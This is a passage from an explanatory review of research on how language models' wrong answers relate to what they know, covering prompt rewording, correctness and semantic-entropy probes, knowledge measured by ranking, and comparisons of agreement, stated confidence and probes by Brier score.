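A person who knows something may still be right to reconsider when several informed people disagree. Suppose someone is 95% sure of one of two possible answers, and three independent informants, each right 80% of the time, all give the other. The odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of the first answer, and each informant's answer divides them by 4. That leaves odds of 19 to 64, or about 23% confidence, so it is sensible to switch. A model might also repeat the group's answer out of deference, even though it would still give its original answer alone.

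Two details of the experiment weaken this defence, though neither makes it unreasonable to switch. The prompt asked the model for "your own best answer based on your training", and other AI systems tend to share errors, so their agreement deserves less weight than that of independent informants. The difference between high-scoring and low-scoring questions doesn't show whether switching is reasonable, since a belief with less support should change more in response to the same testimony.

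There is also direct evidence that the models often still had the right answer after abandoning it. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider its reply, accuracy on low-scoring questions fell by 16.0% instead of 28.8%. The conflict tests therefore measure how well an answer holds up against contrary claims, and a model can fail them even when it knows the answer.

In another version of the test, the other participants said only true things about a wrong candidate and never answered the main question. One question was which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, and the model had answered Queen Emma in every sample. The researchers then showed it an earlier exchange confirming that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, and it switched to Queen Victoria. Her reign is no evidence that she founded a hospital in Hawaii, but a reader might still take the exchange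 as a hint because the prompt presented it as something to read before answering. To avoid this objection completely, an experiment must add nothing to the prompt that bears on the answer.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a model as able to answer a question only if one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 all matched the right answer exactly. They then asked the question again after a short introduction and checked whether the greedy answer was now wrong.

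In one introduction, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a hard test and only need to pass. Neither introduction asserts anything about the answer, but the second has a different flaw. Alice is "the smarter of the two" and Bob gives the answers, so a model that plays Bob convincingly should get some questions wrong.

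Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap in probability between that token and the second most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. They call these cases CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

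*HACK*, the follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), removes most of the doubt about role-playing by adding plain instructions to be accurate and everyday requests that human annotators rated as neutral. With these prompts, three base models wrongly answered 4% to 12% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

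The instruction may not explain the whole change, because the first test showed the model three worked examples and the second showed it only one. But the new prompt contained no evidence for the Arctic fox, so testimony can't explain the change. Among errors of this kind in the everyday requests, 9% to 43% passed the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

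Few questions can have received six right answers partly by luck, because only 3% to 5% of all the questions produced a mix of right and wrong answers.

Simhi and colleagues also checked with steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity to push it towards true answers. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should help mainly when the model already has the fact. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had passed, and 5% to 7% of those on questions it had failed six times out of six. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

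The high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On real Google searches, Mistral's sets of high-certainty errors from two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Trying a second wording would therefore expose many of these errors but miss some.

### How one phrase can decide an answer

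One possible cause is that a word in the question leads the model to choose a familiar name. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, asked a model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question described a musician on the Warner Bros. label who had never been associated with the All-Stars. Both men were on the label, but only Stewart had no association with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, and the researchers suggest this is because it associates him more strongly with the label than it does Stewart.

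To test this explanation, they blanked out single phrases in questions about scientists, such as the name of an award, and measured how the model's preference between two candidates changed. The effect was about as large when the original answer was right as when it was wrong, so heavy dependence on one phrase does not by itself indicate an error. The direction of the change is more informative, because blanking out an influential phrase often moved the preference towards the right candidate when the original answer was wrong, but more often towards a tie when it was right. A detector based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where the model had the necessary knowledge.

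Tong and colleagues also trained models on 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often one fact about each person appeared. As a fact appeared more often, all three models increasingly favoured the person it was about. The frequency of a fact in training can therefore sway a model's choice even when the question contains enough information to decide.

The testimony objection doesn't apply to this design, which only removes words. But removing a real clue can also make a different answer reasonable, so a changed answer is a warning sign only if the removed phrase should not have determined the answer.

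### Errors that some rewording corrects

Rewording can change many individual answers while barely changing the overall score. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions, changing details such as the order of the options, the instructions and the worked examples. They always took the model's most probable option as its answer, so repeating a prompt would give perfect agreement.

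GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, scored close to 29% on a set of medical questions whatever the prompt, but 52% of its answers changed under at least one prompt. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, only 23% changed. The model answered about 20% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so it gave the same wrong answer under every prompt to at least 57% of them.

Two models can make the same mistake in these two ways. In one medical question, a pregnant woman has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. The base version of Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

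Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turn this difference into a way of classifying errors. If a model gets a question wrong, they try up to 30 paraphrases, three versions of the instructions and five decoding settings. An error is a "semantic illusion" if any of these produces the right answer. The name comes from a question that catches many people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". (Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, answers that change arbitrarily.)

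The researchers classified errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and SimpleQA questions, using ten paraphrases. They then added a fourth instruction to say "I don't know" if the model was uncertain.

| Type of error | Three instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right under some condition | 62% | 64% |
| Always wrong, never in doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Always wrong, sometimes in doubt | 2% | 32% |

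Most of the persistent errors were thus replaced at least once by an admission of ignorance. That is encouraging, but a single admission under any condition is enough to move an error to the last row. The table also doesn't cover how often the same invitation leads a model to express doubt about a correct answer.

Hints in the paraphrases can't explain the corrected errors, because Kim and colleagues checked that, on average, the paraphrases gave the model almost no extra information about the right answer. The labelling of errors as persistent or correctable also became fairly stable at around ten paraphrases, although adding more can still change an error's label from persistent to correctable.

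Some correctable errors may not conceal knowledge, because a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Among these errors, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model that guessed correctly one time in twenty would get at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts 79% of the time. Such luck is unlikely when a question has thousands of possible answers, but quite possible when only a few are plausible. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which a model answers the original question correctly but fails on a paraphrase. It treats such failures as a sign of unstable knowledge, while granting that it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact.

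The classification predicts which errors are easier to fix. Correction methods based on uncertainty, which used only the original question, fixed 30% of the correctable errors they detected and 4% of the persistent ones. Some difference is expected, because an answer a model sometimes gives is easier to bring out than one it never gives.

### When a model checks its own work

A model can also apply a concept one way when it writes something and another way when it checks the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models for this inconsistency, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, across 491 concepts. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2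 scored 0.13.

Asking again would not have revealed most of these failures. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their tests five times each, on average 92% of the runs matched the test's most common result. The design also avoids the testimony objection, because the only new material in the second prompt is the model's own work. The tests don't show whether the model made the mistake when writing or when checking.

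Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of physician-confirmed medical errors made by language models and measured how often each model repeated them. More consistent models repeated more of the errors, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on medical exam questions. They estimate that an increase in consistency from 0.5 to 0.8 is associated with 40% higher odds of repeating an error.

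This result comes from only ten models, which differ in many other ways. For example, a model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent and might also overlook mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept. The result is therefore a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't help us judge whether a particular consistent answer is right.

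### What rewording adds to resampling

Taking one sample from each of ten wordings takes about as much compute as taking ten samples from one wording. If all ten answers match, the answer stayed the same across changes in both seed and phrasing, which are separate sources of error in generalizability theory. If they differ, sampling one of the wordings repeatedly can show whether chance alone would have produced the disagreement.

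In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 600 of the 700 unanimous answers were right and 100 were wrong. Suppose rewording changed half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. That would leave 540 right and 50 wrong, so 92% of the unchanged answers would be right, compared with 86% of the original 700. But a user would also start to doubt 60 right answers.

The figure of a tenth is consistent with what *HACK* found for a single change of prompt, and ten rewordings would probably have a larger effect. The figure of a half is a guess. Kim and colleagues found that 62% of errors were correctable, but they counted errors that changing the decoding settings corrected, and resampling might have exposed those anyway. Errors that a model repeats under one fixed prompt are presumably harder to correct.

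Disagreement across wordings is good evidence that an answer is unstable, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the same model gave both the polar bear and the Arctic fox as answers. Agreement across wordings is better evidence of a settled answer than agreement across seeds, but a settled answer can still be a misconception. No number of paraphrases would have exposed the errors that stayed wrong under every condition, but an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" exposed most of them.

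## Signals inside the network that agreement misses

Repeated sampling shows only the answers a model gives. If a network also computes information that barely affects what it writes, more samples will not reveal it. Researchers usually look for such information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Several studies report that a probe can identify correct answers that a model rarely or never gives. Whether this means the model knows those answers depends on what information the probe has learned to use.

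### How to build a correctness probe

A researcher asks a model a few thousand questions with known answers and labels each reply right or wrong. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. For every reply, the researcher saves the list from one layer at one token, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be higher for right replies than for wrong ones. The researcher measures the classifier's AUROC on questions that were not used to train it.

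Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, set the weights in a very simple way. They averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

A new list of activations h then gets the score

(h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new list (4.5, 2) scores (2 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = 0.4. The average right answer scores 2.5 and the average wrong one −2.5, so the new case leans slightly towards right. Most other studies use logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels.

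Researchers choose the layer by trying several on a separate set of questions, and layers from the middle onwards usually work best. The choice of token matters too. Many earlier probes read only the last token, but the answer can come before it, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Orgad, Toker and colleagues compared several token positions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

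| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| No probe: lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The probe performed best when it was applied to the answer itself. Its advantage over the model's token scores varied. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the token scores.

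### Choosing among 30 samples

Orgad and colleagues then compared the probes with repeated sampling. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by how the answers were distributed. For each category, they trained a probe to recognize it using only the activations from the greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models.

| Pattern across 30 samples | AUROC of the probe |
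|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| One right and one wrong answer at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

The network's activity shows fairly clearly that a model will give different answers across samples, but gives little sign that it will keep repeating a wrong one. This fits with Tan and colleagues' results, in which probes scored lower on self-consistent errors.

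The researchers also used a probe to score all 30 samples and pick the highest-scoring one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories, such as questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. It hardly rose on questions the model usually got right.

The large gains depend partly on how the researchers sorted the questions. Suppose the right answer appears in 6 of 30 samples and the same wrong answer appears in the other 24. A majority vote is always wrong on such questions, while a random pick is right 20% of the time. A probe that is right 35% of the time would beat the vote by 35 points but the random pick by only 15. Even so, a probe that beats a random pick must be detecting something that distinguishes right samples from wrong ones.

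### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues put a number on knowledge in their ranking sense, which allows a fair comparison between a model's activations and its outputs. They take a set of plausible answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

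For a given fact, K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or P(True). Internal scores can also use the model's activations, for example through a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if its average K over many facts is clearly higher with an internal score than with any external score.

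One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B's outputs and a probe on its activations scored six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
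| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. About three in four samples would be "BMW", so agreement would point to the wrong company.

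K measures only the order of the scores. The probe's highest score here is 0.465, so a user who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including both correct ones.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician, all of which are hard to guess. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1, and a larger model judged which answers were right. If the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

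The probe gave a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well for Llama. Anyone can therefore recover some of the knowledge that sampling misses by asking the model to judge a proposed answer.

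### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. "Volvo Buses" is one such answer. The share was 7.2% when no sample could also be right in any wording and the answer's probability had to be below 1%, which is about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong.

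Counting samples could not have found these answers, because none of the samples contained them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the published counts for the marriage questions imply an average of over 200 different candidates per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. A more serious worry is that the reference answer was the only candidate the model had not written. If it looked different from the others, for example because it gave a person's name in a more standard form, the probe might have responded to that difference.

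The practical gain from the probe was small. Greedy answers were right on 21.2% of questions, majority votes on 22.0%, and the probe's choices on 23.7%. The samples included a right answer on 44.3% of questions, so the probe missed many that were available. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe's choices were right on 32.0% of questions, so much of the benefit depends on someone else supplying the right answer.

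### What else a probe might learn

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might pick up facts from its training set instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question. A linear classifier trained on other couples can't have learned whom a new person married, so that information has to come from the model's activations.

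Some of the gap between the probe and P(True) may still come from the labels. P(True) used the model as it was, while the probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions how to weight the model's activations for this task. But the probe did almost as well with half as many questions, and Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 examples. If a probe needs so little training, the information is probably easy to read from the activations.

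#### Clues in the question

A probe can also score well by recognizing what a question is about. Suppose a model is right on 90% of science questions and 10% of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A classifier that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.90, though it couldn't separate the facts the model knows from those it doesn't within either subject.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found conditions close to this in a real dataset, where Llama-3-8B was nearly always right in some subjects and nearly always wrong in others. The form of a question can also hint at whether the answer will be right, because a model that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no open ones. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well one could predict errors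 from the question alone and subtracting that from a detector's score. They conclude from this measure that existing detectors rely heavily on the questions.

This objection is much weaker against the ranking test. All the candidates in a ranking answer the same question, so a probe that used only the question would give them equal scores, and K would be 0. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. They used only questions for which the model's greedy answer was correct, so the probe could not succeed by learning which questions were easy.

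Cencerrado and colleagues instead probed only the question. They recorded the model's activations at the question's last token, before the model had written anything, and used them to predict whether its answer would be right. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model. They trained both the probe and the classifier on trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

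| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Years of birth | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.50 | 0.57 |

For the five smaller models, the text classifier did better on new trivia, but the probe did better on most of the other factual questions. The text classifier had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question were hard, which was less useful for other questions, and the probe must have detected something more general.

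The scores seem to reflect confidence more than truth. When models replied "I don't know", their scores were at the low end of the scale. Among Mistral-7B's right answers about birth years, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But A. A. Milne also scored very high, even though the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A question-only probe also gives every possible answer to a question the same score, so it can't help choose between them.

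#### Whose difficulty the probe measures

A probe may detect that a question is hard for language models in general, rather than that this model lacks the answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. Over whole test sets, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

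The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage. They closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score, typically a gain of 0.02 or 0.03. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same advantage on two of three factual datasets. In mathematics, no model had a reliable advantage.

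Question-only probes therefore mostly measure how difficult a question is for models in general, and detect a little about the particular model. Ashuach and colleagues probed only the questions, so their results don't show what answer probes measure.

#### Clues in the answer's appearance

When a model writes freely, its mistakes may be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs the same layers several times. For each of 39 questions, a probe chose one of four sampled answers, which included both right and wrong ones. It chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a rule that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line was right 35 times. Most sets of four included an answer with no readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough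 to choose a right one.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same problem when models wrote their own conclusions to logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe scored 0.818. The model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

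The candidates in the ranking study were short names, which can contain fewer such clues. A probe could still learn, for example, that full names are right more often than partial ones.

#### Transfer to other tasks

If probes detect a general signal of truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this on every pairing of ten datasets, and most AUROCs were above 0.5. But the probes rarely beat a simple, training-free measure based on the model's token scores. They did transfer between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on trivia worked on questions about cities and birth years but did little better than chance on grade-school mathematics.

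These results are evidence against a single internal marker of truth that works for every subject. They don't settle whether a probe trained on some facts can detect whether the model knows other facts. But a user who wants to rely on a probe needs labelled examples from the same kind of task.

### Probes that predict agreement

A probe can also learn to predict agreement itself. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, calculated the semantic entropy, and labeled each question as high or low. They trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the model's activations for a single answer. This needs no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs only one sample per question instead of ten.

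The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, so how much the samples will vary is largely determined before the model begins to answer.

Yes-or-no questions partly explain the top score. One dataset of medical questions included many of them, and they allow little variety in the answers, so detecting that form was enough to predict low entropy. To check that the probes detected more than question form, the researchers gave the model trivia questions with a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although its training data had included no questions with passages.

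These probes also detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on the kind of questions used in training. On new kinds of questions, they did better by 2 to 11 AUROC points on average, depending on the model. Actual sampling did better still in most comparisons, but took about ten times as much computation.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that probes for agreement transfer better than probes for correctness because agreement is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. They also found that activations predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. In measurement theory terms, the network's activity is a better guide to an answer's reliability than to its validity. Even a perfect probe for agreement would miss the errors that the model repeats across samples, just as sampling does.

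### Information that reaches the output

Some knowledge that seems hidden is in the model's output probabilities. In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument forms it had not seen in training.

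The researchers then measured the margin between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". The model scored "yes" higher in every case, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Without any training, the margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins so that a cut-off of 0 worked.

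At temperature 1, a margin of 2.9 means a 95% chance of "yes" rather than "no". Ten samples from a question at that cut-off would all be "yes" about 59% of the time. The useful difference is between, say, a 99% and a 90% chance of "yes". Ten samples are too few to measure that difference, but someone with access to the probabilities could read it directly.

The probe added less in larger models. At 8 billion parameters, the margin's AUROC was 0.980 and the probe's was 0.989. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output, but was missed because the cut-off was badly placed.

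This explanation doesn't fully account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Their measure depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. They also compared the probe with P(True), which contains the same kind of information as the margin, and the probe still ranked answers better. The tasks differed too, since a model checking an argument is given all the premises, while a model naming a musician's record label has to recall an obscure fact. Even in the newer study, the probe still scored clearly higher (0.704 to 0.587) when the smallest model had to follow short routes on a grid, a task it could only partly do.

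The two cases also differ in how well they show that the model can use the information. Given four worked examples, the small model began to act on information that had made no difference to its answers, which is good evidence that the information is available to the model and not just to the probe. There is no such evidence for the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. They meet the ranking definition of knowledge, but not Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a belief in producing its output. The ranking test also needs a thousand judged answers per question, which kept Gekhman and colleagues from trying models above 9 billion parameters. It is not known whether the gap shrinks in larger models, as it did for logical arguments.

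### Recalling something false

A probe might also detect that a model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama, who has strong links with Chicago but was born in Honolulu. A model may use the same association to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago and incorrectly that he was born there.

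The researchers looked for these errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as associated with the name if the block changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were of this type, and the name had less influence on the rest.

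The researchers then trained separate probes for the two types. Probes on the final token distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. The probability of the answer did no better than chance on associated errors (0.49), and methods that compare several samples also performed poorly. Some difference between the types is expected, because the researchers defined them by how the model processed the name. But the probe for associated errors was trained on 1,000 examples of them, so its low score is strong evidence that these errors look much like true recall inside the network.

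Training the model to decline such questions had the same problem. Llama declined 82% of new questions of the same type after training on 1,000 unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on 1,000 associated errors.

Associated errors are most common on well-known subjects. For subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most readers, the figures were 14% and 34%. Nearly three in ten mistakes about the most-read subjects were therefore associated errors, which both probes and repeated sampling have trouble detecting.

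## Agreement, stated confidence and probes compared on the same questions

Researchers often treat agreement, stated confidence and probes as interchangeable ways to find out whether a model knows an answer. Psychologists test such assumptions with a standard method from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, in which Campbell and Fiske (1959) described reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two samples from one prompt are about as similar as two measurements can be, so agreement between them is closer to reliability. Counting matching samples, asking the model for its confidence and running a classifier on its activations are much less alike, so if all three pick out the same answers, they have convergent validity.

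Two measures can correlate highly for an irrelevant reason. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so they probably captured a general opinion of each child. Similarly, two confidence signals that are both high on easy questions and low on hard ones will correlate across a mixed test, even if neither separates right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty.

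The three signals also come from the same network, so a misconception in its weights can make the samples match and raise both the stated confidence and the probe's score. If the signals converged, that would therefore be good evidence that they measure one thing inside the model, but checking how closely that thing follows the truth requires an answer key.

### How closely the signals track one another

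In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to choose answers and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. When they averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the two measures was 0.48. On individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other.

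Much of this weakness comes from the narrow range of the ratings. If a model reports 9 out of 10 for nearly every question, its ratings can hardly correlate with anything. Ratings tended to follow the probabilities better in models that used more of the scale, although this did not make them well calibrated. For two sets of open questions, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy from five samples instead of answer probabilities. The correlation with stated confidence again varied between models and was higher for trivia than for questions about a conversation.

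Agreement can also change while stated confidence stays the same. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to forecast news events. As the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. Stated confidence was too high throughout, but unlike agreement, it did not depend on temperature, which does not change what the model knows.

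### What the Brier score measures

AUROC ignores calibration, and calibration error ignores how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

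In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

B = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, one groups answers with the same confidence. Calibration error in this formula is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. (Forecasters call it "reliability", but it doesn't measure repeatability.) Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the signal sorts answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and is the same for every signal on the same answers.

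Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in one half of a test and 30% in the other half, or 60% overall. The table compares three signals.

| Confidence on the two halves | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

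The signal that always gives the average has perfect calibration but the worst Brier score. The last signal has by far the largest calibration error, but its Brier score is nearly as good as that of the signal above it because both separate the two halves equally well.

### A preregistered comparison of small models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared agreement, stated confidence and probes in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions each: popular and obscure subjects from PopQA, SimpleQA, grade-school mathematics, and easier and harder competition mathematics. They fixed their hypotheses and the rules for judging them before running the study. For each question they drew ten samples at temperature 0.8, asked for stated confidence in three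 formats, and applied a probe to the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

All three signals were available for 842 test questions, which came from 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | Brier score | Resolution | Calibration error (squared) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.068 |
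| Probe | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence | 0.171 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

Always giving a confidence of 28% would produce a Brier score of 0.202, which is also the highest possible resolution on these questions. Agreement achieved about 32% of that maximum, the probe 25% and stated confidence 16%. But agreement had the worst expected calibration error of the three.

Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated these scores separately for each combination, which removes most overconfidence. Before recalibration, when the models gave a number from 0 to 100, 87% of their replies were 90 or higher.

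Recalibrating each combination separately also raises resolution, because a signal that gave only each combination's average accuracy would still separate easy question sets from hard ones. The effect can be large. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Campbell and Fiske warned about this kind of correlation.

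#### Three ways of asking for confidence

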